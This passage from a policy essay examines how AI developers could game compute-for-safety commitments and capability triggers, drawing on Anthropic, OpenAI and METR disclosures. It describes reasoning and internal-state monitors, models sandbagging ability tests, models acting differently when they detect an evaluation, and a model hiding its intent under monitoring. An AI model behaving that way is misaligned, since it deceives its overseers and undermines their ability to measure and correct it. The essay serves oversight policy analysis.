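Both kinds of rule depend on a count of safety compute, and a developer can raise that count without doing any more safety research. The example developer starts with 45 units of compute for customers, 50 for capability research and 5 for safety. The table shows what happens to the count as the developer reclassifies work it was already doing, without changing what any chip is used for.

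| What the developer counts | Customers and operations | Capability research | Safety | Safety as share of all compute | Safety as share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | 45 | 50 | 5 | 5% | 9.1% |
| Plus 6 units of research that also improves its products | 45 | 44 | 11 | 11% | 20% |
| Plus 4 units of misuse filters on customer traffic | 41 | 44 | 15 | 15% | 25.4% |
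| And 14 units of staff use of its own models leave the R&D total | 55 | 30 | 15 | 15% | 33.3% |

The developer ends at the one-third that Bengio and colleagues asked for, after passing the 25 percent step of the illustrative rising schedule one line earlier. The last move raises the share only if it is measured against R&D compute, because safety's share of all compute stays at 15 percent. The other two moves raise both shares.

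A share that rises with capability can be inflated in another way. A developer that expects to cross a trigger next year can count its dual-purpose research as capability work until then, and reclassify it as safety work when the higher share takes effect. Under a constant share, it can do this only once, when the commitment begins.

### Research that makes models safer and better

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In 2017, researchers including Jan Leike and Dario Amodei showed, in a project partly about safety, that the method could teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. A developer that uses compute for it today gets both a better-behaved model and a more pleasant product from the same GPU-hours.

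The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of this kind. It doubts that a regulator could separate the two parts, because the company knows far more about its own projects than the regulator does.

The reported safety share depends heavily on the convention used. Suppose the example developer's 55 units of R&D compute consist of 2 units of pure safety work, 3 of safety work that also improves capability a little, 6 of work that helps safety and capability equally, and 44 of capability research. Larsen and Dean count compute with any positive effect on capability as capability compute, which leaves safety with 2 units, or 3.6 percent. Anthropic counts only the last two categories as capability compute, so safety has 5 units, or 9.1 percent. A company that counted everything with a real safety benefit as safety compute would report 11 units, or 20 percent.

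The strictest convention is the hardest to abuse, but it would let a developer fill its share with work on safety methods that nobody would ever use, while excluding work on any method good enough to go into its products.

The Institute for Progress uses an even wider definition, which includes preparing society for AI. It could cover a tool that finds security holes in hospital software. Such a tool is useful, and the developer might also sell it.

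Even when dual-purpose work has a real safety benefit, the promise has added nothing if the developer would have funded the work anyway. Requiring the developer to apply its definition to the year before the promise as well would partly fix this. In the table, a company that used the third line's definition would have to report 25.4 percent for both years, and readers would see that nothing had changed. This would expose changes of definition, but not a manager's decision to file a particular capability project under safety.

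### Whether monitoring is safety research

OpenAI's monitoring system, which adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers, is the largest borderline case so far. According to The Next Web, it covers all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools, and all inference with Astra. One part checks the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and classifiers monitor the model's internal state. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and the run stops if staff can't clear the flag in that time.

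There is a fair case for counting this monitoring as safety work. It lowers the risk from the models OpenAI is running now, and the AI Futures Project lists better monitoring among the kinds of safety work that need a lot of compute. The flagged cases also give researchers real misbehaviour to study.

But OpenAI needs the system to keep running its riskiest work, which makes the compute look more like part of running capability research. If a developer monitored all of that research at a 20 percent overhead, monitoring would be 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 16.7 percent, of its R&D compute. Without running any safety experiments, the developer would exceed the 10 or 15 percent that Zhang Hongjiang suggested. The true figure would be lower, because the overhead applies only to the inference being monitored, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its total compute that is.

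Anthropic's monitors are an example of what such compute does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's September disclosure, states that a real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion AI agent decisions from August that Anthropic analysed. A second system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Nearly all of this computation therefore confirms that actions were routine. The 50 cases may be very valuable to researchers, but they account for a tiny part of the compute.

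The most workable rule is probably to count building and testing monitors as safety work, but not the compute that runs them on live activity. Larsen and Dean's proposed company logs come close to this, since they give monitoring its own category and tie each entry to the workloads it watches. Under this rule, a developer would get no safety credit for a measure that may prevent more harm this year than any experiment, so the rule might need a separate requirement for how much risky work the developer monitors. Monitoring can't replace research, however. OpenAI's earlier study found that watching a model's reasoning "does not eliminate all misbehavior and can cause a model to hide its intent".

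### Old chips and idle chips

Counting chips can overstate the safety share even when all work is labeled accurately. Suppose a developer has 1,000 old chips and 1,000 new ones that are each four times as powerful. If it gives its safety team 200 old chips, the team has 10 percent of the chips but 4 percent of the computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got its small allocation on the company's oldest hardware.

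Weighting chips by power fixes most of this, but someone has to choose the weights. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing doesn't give the proportions of each. If the safety team worked mainly on one type, a generous conversion ratio for that type would raise the safety share. Larsen and Dean want developers to publish their conversion ratios with every disclosure.

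A simpler way to inflate the share is to assign idle chips to a safety team. Idle chips include spares, machines that are down and new racks that haven't started work. In Larsen and Dean's invented disclosure, the developer could raise its safety share from 4 to 11 percent this way. Counting the GPU-hours that logged jobs use, instead of the chips a team holds, would prevent this, although a developer could still inflate the count by rerunning old experiments.

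### Moving work out of the base

Gan reports that Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Identifying which of these uses an hour of compute went to requires the company's records, because the chips alone don't show it.

Tom's Hardware calculated that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and free users for at most $640 million. It calculated that at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The filing doesn't divide that sum any further.

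Internal use is the easiest part of the base to reclassify. An agent that writes code for a training run is doing R&D, and one that fixes the billing page isn't, but many agents improve tools that research and business teams share. If a one-third requirement applied to the whole $5.93 billion, safety would need $1.98 billion. Anthropic could cut that by about $330 million, to $1.64 billion, just by calling $1 billion of the total ordinary business use.

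Moving the same $1 billion into the cost of serving customers would be more awkward. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after that cost, and the extra billion would lower this to about 79 cents. A company selling its shares to the public wouldn't want to report that drop. A rule could use this reluctance by requiring the safety report to use the same categories as the financial accounts, so that shrinking the research base would make the business look worse. The check wouldn't work for internal use, because the accounts put it in the same R&D line as training.

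A developer can also move research outside the company. The AI Futures Project describes how an outside firm could use the developer's public service to generate training data, or to run a model through practice tasks, and then sell the graded results back. The chips would be counted as serving customers, even though their output goes into the developer's next model. The project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or logs of customer use.

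Larsen and Dean would allow such training but count it toward the capability total. In their example, 2 percent of compute both serves customers and feeds back into training, which raises that total from 64 to 66 percent. They warn that companies can use outside compute and misclassify research without explicit deception. Once a company manages itself by a number, its staff have a reason to put work where it isn't counted.

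### Anthropic's 6 and 12 percent

Anthropic has disclosed more about its safety share than any other developer. The press accounts agree on a figure of 6 percent for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 but differ on a second figure, 12 percent.

Soni reported the 12 percent as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the figure the same meaning. But in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), it is the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research on any topic. The range Ghaffary gave depended on the type of research, which fits Soni's reading, so EconoTimes is probably wrong.

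On Soni's reading, and if AI-driven research is part of the R&D total, the two figures together reveal a little more. Let a be the fraction of R&D compute that AI-driven research uses, and r safety's share of the rest. Then

0.12a + r(1 − a) = 0.06.

Since r can't be negative, a can't exceed one-half. If a is one-quarter, r is 4 percent. The remaining compute probably includes the big training runs, which are capability work and would lower the average. The 12 percent may therefore be a fair guide to what Anthropic's agents work on, but the 6 percent is the figure to compare with a promised share of R&D compute.

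Among other caveats, Anthropic said its safety figures leave out work that helped safety and capability equally. Nobody outside the company knows how much compute that work used. If it used 10 percent of the R&D total, counting half of it as safety work would raise the safety share from 6 percent to 11, and counting all of it would raise it to 16.

Anthropic also said that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't reflect its whole safety effort, according to IT之家. Business Today reports the company's explanation that some of the work depends more on human expertise. The experiments by Chen and colleagues, which needed little compute, support this. The argument is also convenient for a company with a low share, and it would be a reason to doubt any large compute target, including one-third.

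Anthropic also expects the numbers to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down. More seriously, the accounts leave it unclear whether the 6 percent includes monitoring. Soni and Business Today describe it as safety work, while Ghaffary describes it as safety monitoring. If half of it went to monitoring live agents, research would get 3 percent.

### Estimates from outside

Outsiders can't see compute logs, so they have counted people and publications. Glass.ai, a data company, identified 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 people at AI firms, a little over 3 percent. The firms dispute the figure. An outside count probably misses people whose job titles don't mention safety, such as an engineer who spends half her time on monitoring, while the firms' own counts would tend to include too many people. Neither count would measure how many chips those people use.

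Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke had a Google language model estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, then fitted a trend for each company. Anthropic's safety share fell steadily up to 2025, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. The uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly overlap, so the ranking of the companies means little.

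The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, who suggested that the company's product teams might have become more vocal. A reader traced part of the fall to the study having missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many safety results. Another reader objected that DeepMind's large output in other sciences lowers its safety share.

The most damaging objection is that laboratories rarely publish the research that improves their best models. A company that kept all its capability work secret and published three safety papers a year would score 100 percent. OpenAI's rising share could reflect more safety work or more secrecy about its other research. Finke described the result as an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful link to the quantity of interest, which is about right. The share of publications is a poor basis for a commitment, because a developer could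 meet the target by publishing less capability research.

### A rule that everything on safety compute be published

The AI Futures Project's main remedy avoids the question of what counts as safety. Its proposal reserves a minimum share of compute, eventually about 25 percent, for safety research whose results and code the company must publish. A company could also donate the compute to outside safety non-profits.

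Suppose a developer runs a capability experiment on its ordinary compute and finds a better way to train models. It pays for the chips and keeps the advantage. If it runs the same experiment on safety compute, it still pays for the chips but must publish the result, which its rivals can then read. When most of a discovery's value comes from being ahead, disguising capability research as safety work returns much less for the same money. Auditing also becomes easier, since an auditor can check whether a company has published its work more easily than judge what the work was for.

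Full publication would also do harm, as the project acknowledges. A company that had to reveal everything would keep its newest models and production code out of its safety experiments, making the research less relevant to the systems it is meant to make safe. The proposal therefore has four parts.

1. Start at around 5 percent of compute, low enough that the public would be fine even if companies spent all of it on capability research.
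2. Require companies to publish all results, and all code except for exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
3. Let safety researchers ask outside auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors see the full records and make sure that any capability progress gets published.
4. Adjust the terms until the work produces safety progress without much capability progress, then raise the share to about 25 percent.

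The pilot stage is a sensible precaution because it limits how much a company could gain by disguising capability research as safety work. The project's wider plan gives customers at least 70 percent of compute, so a 5 percent pilot leaves up to 25 percent for capability research. If a company secretly used the whole pilot share for capability research, that research would speed up by about 10 percent, on Gan's assumption that speed grows with the square root of compute. At the final stage, with 25 percent for safety and 5 percent for capability, the same deception would give capability research six times the compute and almost two and a half times the speed.

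Developers could still get around the rule in several ways. A developer gains from any delay between a discovery and its publication, and if AI agents can turn a finding into a better model within weeks, a delay of a few months would preserve most of the advantage. A trick that works only with the company's secret architecture or private data would also help rivals very little even if published, and the exception for architecture would protect it.

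The rule also doesn't exclude worthless work. A company that had to use 25 percent of its compute for safety could have its agents write thousands of dull but publishable studies that advance neither capabilities nor safety. It would be paying a lot to achieve nothing, so most companies would probably prefer research that is useful to them, which could easily mean content moderation or making customer service bots more polite.

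Some of the most useful safety work can't be published. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon produce details that shouldn't be public, and new ways of getting past a model's safeguards shouldn't be public until someone has fixed them. These projects would need redactions, and the more work qualifies for redaction, the more the rule depends on auditors' judgement, which it was meant to avoid. The publication requirement does, however, keep customer monitoring out of the safety share, because no company could publish its customers' conversations.

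The largest difficulty is that publishing a by-product lets other companies use it. In modelling its plan, the project assumes that safety research on 25 percent of compute will advance capability as much as another 5 percent spent on capability research, which doubles the 5 percent the plan allots to it directly. If three equal companies followed the rule but the by-products stayed private, each would have the equivalent of 10 percent for capability research. If all three published theirs, and none of the findings overlapped, each would have the equivalent of 20 percent. Capability research would then run about 40 percent faster in every company, still well below full speed but noticeably faster than the regulator intended. Real findings would overlap, so this is an upper limit. The rule removes the reason to cheat but not the spillover, and companies abroad that aren't bound by it could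 read the papers too.

### Auditors who estimate the spillover

The project's alternative keeps the research private. Outside auditors would check that the company used the compute for safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by building any capability insights into its best models. The regulator would then adjust the required share according to the size of this spillover.

The proposal does not specify whether a large spillover should raise or lower the requirement. Lowering it would reward the behaviour the auditors are meant to catch, because a developer that chose safety projects for their commercial value would owe less safety compute, whereas raising it would make that developer owe more.

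The upward version can be calculated for the example developer. Under a one-third rule, it must put 18.3 of its 55 units of R&D compute into safety, which leaves 36.7 for capability research. If auditors find that a fifth of its safety compute is in effect capability research and credit only the rest, it must put in 22.9 units to get credit for 18.3. That leaves 32.1 units of declared capability research. The uncredited fifth of the safety compute adds 4.6, so the effective total is still 36.7, the amount the rule allows.

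An error in estimating the spillover changes the result fairly little. If the true spillover were two-fifths and the auditors still estimated one-fifth, effective capability research would be 41.3 units and would run about 6 percent faster than intended. The same error would have a larger effect at higher safety shares, because the spillover would be larger relative to the open research.

The hard part is estimating how much compute an insight is worth. Auditors could train two small models, one with the new insight and one without, and work out how much extra capability compute would have produced the same gain. But some insights help only in much larger models or in combination with others, and the company's own researchers would be the first to know. The auditors would need nearly the same access as employees, and a company with a lot of money at stake would dispute every estimate. The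 company would also have started using a January discovery by the time auditors estimated its value in March.

Random sampling would make the first half of the auditors' job easier. Larsen and Dean suggest that each disclosure, perhaps every two weeks, include descriptions of about 30 projects drawn at random from the work that a developer reports as non-capability, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. If a tenth of that compute were disguised capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one disguised project. If the disguised share were 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent for any one sample, but a year of samples would almost certainly include one.

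A mislabelled project can be sampled and still go unnoticed, because the reader has to recognise it from the developer's own description. Sampling is therefore good at exposing crude relabelling, such as a large training run filed under safety. It would do much less about a project on making models follow instructions more reliably, because an honest description of that work would fit either safety or capabilities.

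## How capability triggers can be missed, delayed or rewritten

Unlike a constant share of compute, a share that rises with capability depends on measuring capability each time a trigger might be due, and a high result requires the developer to commit more compute to safety. At present the developer usually runs the tests, decides how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and can change the rule.

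### The incentive at a step

In the illustrative schedule, the first trigger raises the safety share from 10 to 25 percent of R&D compute, which cuts the share for capability research from 90 to 75 percent. On Gan's square-root assumption, capability research then runs about 9 percent slower. A developer that stayed just under the trigger for six months would gain about two weeks of research on an equal rival that crossed it. The 15 percent moved to safety can also be a large sum. Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on R&D and internal use in the first half of 2026, and 15 percent of that is about $890 million.

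A smooth schedule removes the jump. Suppose a trigger raises the share from 10 to 25 percent at 185 points on a capability index, and a regulator replaces it with a straight line from 10 percent at 175 points to 25 percent at 195. Each point then adds 0.75 percentage points to the share, so a developer that understates its score by three points saves 2.25 units anywhere on the line. Under the original trigger, the same understatement saves all 15 units if the true score is between 185 and 188, and nothing otherwise. If the true score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 20-point range, the average saving under the trigger is also 2.25 units (15 × 3 ÷ 20).

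The line therefore spreads out the incentive to understate scores without reducing it overall. This still helps, because a developer might risk exposure for 15 units but not for 2.25. But with a step, auditors need a second opinion only on scores near the trigger, whereas with a line every point of every score is worth disputing. The line also needs a measure that works across the whole range, while a step needs one that works around a single level.

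### Tests that run out of hard tasks

METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI ability, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a trigger were set at 40 hours, a model could pass it while its developer truthfully reported that no reliable measurement showed this.

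Whether a trigger fires also depends on how often the model has to succeed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate and 27 minutes at 80 percent. A trigger set at two-hour tasks would have fired at the 50 percent rate but not at 80 percent. METR's upper estimate for the 50 percent horizon was over 20 hours, which it attributed to a shortage of test data.

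Anthropic has run into the same limit in its own policy. Its August 2026 risk report kept the rating for danger from automated research at "low", but the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning its models now score near the top. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic held the rating with noticeably less conviction. Once a test saturates, the developer has to rely more on surveys, interviews and its own judgement, which leave more room for an answer that suits it.

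A rule could treat a saturated test as a crossed trigger. The developer would then have a good reason to pay for harder tests, since only a harder test could show that its models were still below the trigger. But a developer with harmless models and poor tests would also owe the higher share.

### One model, two scores

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that included features OpenAI designed to help the model manage long stretches of information. A capability trigger set at 80 percent would have been met only with the second harness.

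The foundation is right to treat the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies in a ranking, but the higher score is the better guide for a safety trigger because OpenAI's own staff and agents can use whatever set-up works best. If the rule doesn't specify a harness, a developer near a trigger will prefer the one that gives the lower score. A sensible rule would take the best score from any set-up the developer uses internally, although that would still miss set-ups nobody has tried.

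The rule also has to cover unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speedup in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A trigger tied to released models would have lagged behind the systems doing the research.

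### Ability that tests don't bring out

Tests can understate what a model can do. The most innocent cause is a lack of effort by the developer. Without falsifying anything, a developer can make few attempts, give the model poor tools or stop testing early. It has little reason to try harder when a better result would raise the share of computing power it must commit to safety.

A developer could also make its models underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might do this on tests of AI research ability to avoid stricter compute rules. It suggests that outside testers give the model brief extra training (fine-tuning) on research tasks, because this should bring out a hidden ability much faster than it could teach a new one. It also suggests having automated auditors search the company's AI research for signs that anyone trained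 a model to do badly, and using private benchmarks, since a company can't easily prepare a model for questions it hasn't seen.

Models may also behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it. According to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*, Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that some of its models did so when they appeared to recognise an evaluation. This makes a good result on a safety test weaker evidence that a model is safe, and might also make a poor result on an ability test weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

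METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote out during testing. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions meant to show that the results weren't misleading. This is encouraging, but the checklist depends on honest answers from the developer, and METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

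Companies also have a reason to push scores up. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real use. A trigger tied to a score that the company advertises to customers would be harder to evade, because a low score would hurt sales. That protection is weakest for unreleased models, which have no customers.

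### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

The best test so far of a trigger in practice involves safeguards rather than a compute share, but a compute trigger would face the same difficulties. In 2025, Anthropic's policy called for stronger protections once a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher at the company, or speed up AI development too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. "Too much" is open to interpretation. By 2026 the threshold was clearer. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it is the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one.

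Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). That version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of two overall. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

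METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way.

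A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), compared the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores before and after October 2025 and estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is treated as a rough probability range, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

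Opinions differ widely within that range. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's team disagreed on some points. METR warned that messier work, which is harder to grade, may not have sped up as much. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which tends to bring a one-off jump, and that the speed-up is about 1.4 after allowing for that jump. According to 80,000 Hours, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the same report and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration.

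Suppose a compute rule had used this measure and raised the safety share from 10 to 25 percent of R&D compute once the factor reached 2. Ord's 1.4 and METR's calculated 1.97 would both leave the share at 10 percent, although 1.97 is only 0.03 below the trigger. If the share instead rose in a straight line from 10 percent at a factor of 1 to 25 percent at a factor of 2, 1.4 would require 16 percent and 1.97 about 24.5 percent. The gap between 1.97 and 2 would then change the share by only about half a percentage point, but the disagreement between Ord and METR would still change it by eight or nine.

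The argument didn't last long in this case. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic then acknowledged in its latest stock-market filing, as 80,000 Hours describes it, that it had crossed its line, judging by the current pace and by what it expected from its next models. It hadn't said what it would do beyond evaluating the implications. Outside scrutiny probably helped, but even crossing a plain numerical line didn't produce an immediate response.

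Anthropic and METR had disagreed before. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating R&D was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support that claim.

### Changing the rule before or after it applies

A company can also edit a trigger. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define each new level of safeguards by the time it reached the one below. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level protections, it hadn't publicly defined the fourth. A spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for the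 fourth level. It did, but the original promise had also covered tests to warn when a model was approaching them. The company's main list of policy changes didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped the promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed the change.

The bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that this broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He read the new document as a non-binding plan that the company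 could change at any time.

Anthropic can argue that a pause by one company mostly helps its rivals. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do, which is at least candid. The policy also introduced regular risk reports, and the August report gave METR a claim to check. Mowshowitz had doubted that these reports would be worth much, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he changed his mind and praised the company for disclosing things it didn't have to. The revision therefore removed a consequence but added evidence about when that consequence would have applied. Anthropic still chose to delay training its next model that November.

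OpenAI's 20 percent pledge shows that companies can rewrite even a commitment to a constant share of computing power. A commitment whose share rises with capability has more terms to change, because it also specifies a measure, a threshold, a test set-up and a deadline for acting. The company can also see the trigger approaching, so it knows when changing the terms would benefit it most.

Commercial pressure peaks at the same time. In the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's first public filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, along with a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals otherwise. A trigger based on the automation of research would take compute from capability research just as that plan began to work. A future board would then have to keep a promise that threatened its business model, or find a reason to change the trigger. Mowshowitz also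 expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if they have technically crossed it but the crossing seems harmless. He argues that they should honour it anyway.

### What a late trigger costs

When progress speeds up, models improve more during a delay of the same length. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, a trigger that fires six months late allows as much progress as a one-year delay would have at the old pace.

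Safety teams also can't use a sudden increase in compute immediately. The table is based on three assumptions: R&D compute stays at 100 units a year, the safety share should rise from 10 to 25 percent on the day the developer actually crosses the trigger, and an unprepared team needs a year of steady growth to use the larger share.

| Case | Safety compute in the first year | Extra compute compared with 10 percent |
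|---|---|---|
| Trigger on time, team ready | 25 | 15 |
| Trigger on time, team needs a year to grow | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Trigger six months late, team ready | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Trigger six months late, team needs a year to grow | 11.9 | 1.9 |

A team that isn't prepared to use extra compute loses as much of it in the first year as it would if the trigger came six months late. If the team is unprepared and the trigger is also six months late, safety research gets only an eighth of the extra compute that the rule intended for that year. Work by Chen and colleagues suggests that AI agents that run experiments could shorten the time a team needs to make full use of the compute.

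In Gan's model, a constant 14.8 percent share that starts at the beginning of the takeoff period leaves a 58 percent risk of catastrophe. If the share stays at 5 percent for the first six months and then rises to 14.8 percent, the risk is about 64 percent. As with all of Gan's numbers, the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size.

An early false alarm does less harm. If the trigger in the 100-unit example fires six months too soon, the developer loses about two weeks of capability research, and the safety team has an extra half-year to prepare. This is a reason to set triggers low, though a developer that loses two weeks to every false alarm may stop accepting triggers.

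### Margins, several indicators and outside testers

The simplest way to give the safety team enough time is to set the trigger well below the level considered dangerous. The margin should be at least the time the team needs multiplied by the rate of progress on the capability measure. If a score rises by 12 points a year and the team needs a year, the trigger belongs at least 12 points below the dangerous level. If progress then doubles in speed, the same 12 points give the team only six months. A fixed margin therefore gives the least time when progress is fastest, so someone has to recalculate it whenever the pace changes.

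Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a margin of this kind. METR could judge that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but might still have crossed the threshold, which is how an early warning should work. But once a model crosses the threshold, the company has to do something expensive while nothing is visibly wrong.

A rule can also use several indicators. By late 2026 there were several readings of how far AI had taken over research at Anthropic.

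| Indicator | Reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Covers only well-specified tasks |
| Share of AI R&D work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | The company rates its own work |
| Staff reports of their own productivity | About 12 times what it would be without AI | Informal polls and interviews |
| Task-based tests of research ability | Near the top of the scale | Can't show further gains |

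The staff figure comes from users of Anthropic's strongest internal model and, according to The Indian Express, is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. It is hard to reconcile with a doubling of overall progress unless people overestimate their own gains or other parts of the research limit overall progress, both of which are likely. For a trigger, the direction may be more useful than the level, and the first three all point upward.

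If any one indicator can raise the share, the rule misses fewer crossings but gives more false alarms. Suppose each of three indicators misses a real crossing 30 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss a crossing only 2.7 percent of the time, but at least one gives a false alarm 27 percent of the time. In practice the errors won't be independent, because one company supplies the data for all three indicators. Business Today reports that Anthropic sees a risk in using AI systems to rate work that AI has done, and such a bias could distort several indicators at once.

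Outside testing gives the developer less control over the result. The AI Futures Project wants one or more third parties to evaluate internal models, including those never released to the public. METR's review shows that such testing is valuable but slow. It appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it assessed, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more. Testers with permanent access could report sooner, but that would not settle how much they could see and publish.

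### Dates and training compute

A trigger can also be a date instead of a test of ability. A promise to give safety 25 percent of computing power from 1 January 2028 is impossible to sandbag, but whoever picks the date has to forecast progress. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks professionally, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A date based on those forecasts would have come too late.

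The AI Futures Project proposes a date-based rule under which a company could use an AI model for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule tightens automatically as progress speeds up. If progress runs at twice its old speed, a nine-month-old model is as far behind the newest one as an 18-month-old model used to be. The project notes that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the rule too, since in their view it would change little. Auditors would still have to decide whether a given use of AI counts as AI research. The same idea could apply to a safety share, with a higher rate starting a fixed number of months after each new frontier model finishes training, which would give the safety team time to plan.

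Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the other obvious candidate. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue that it is objective, that developers can estimate it before training, and that others can verify it afterwards. Because large training runs cost millions of dollars, a threshold also spares universities and small companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order. The European Union's AI Act also has a compute threshold, as did a bill that California's legislature passed and the governor vetoed.

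Recent progress has exposed the main weakness of compute triggers. Bengio and colleagues found that the gains in reasoning during 2025 came largely without larger training runs. METR was confident that the later acceleration at Anthropic didn't come from faster growth in training compute. If training compute grows at a steady rate, a compute trigger works much like a date. Suppose a regulator set one at the amount of compute that it expected to produce a dangerous ability in two years. If progress then became twice as fast while compute kept growing at the same rate, the ability would arrive after one year and the trigger would fire a year late.

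Pistillo and colleagues recommend using training compute as a first filter, followed by closer scrutiny, with a way to update the threshold. For a safety share, training compute would determine which developers must be tested, and capability tests would determine how much computing power they must commit to safety. Small developers would not have to pay for testing, and large ones could not avoid it by claiming that their models were weak.

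## Who could check and enforce a safety share

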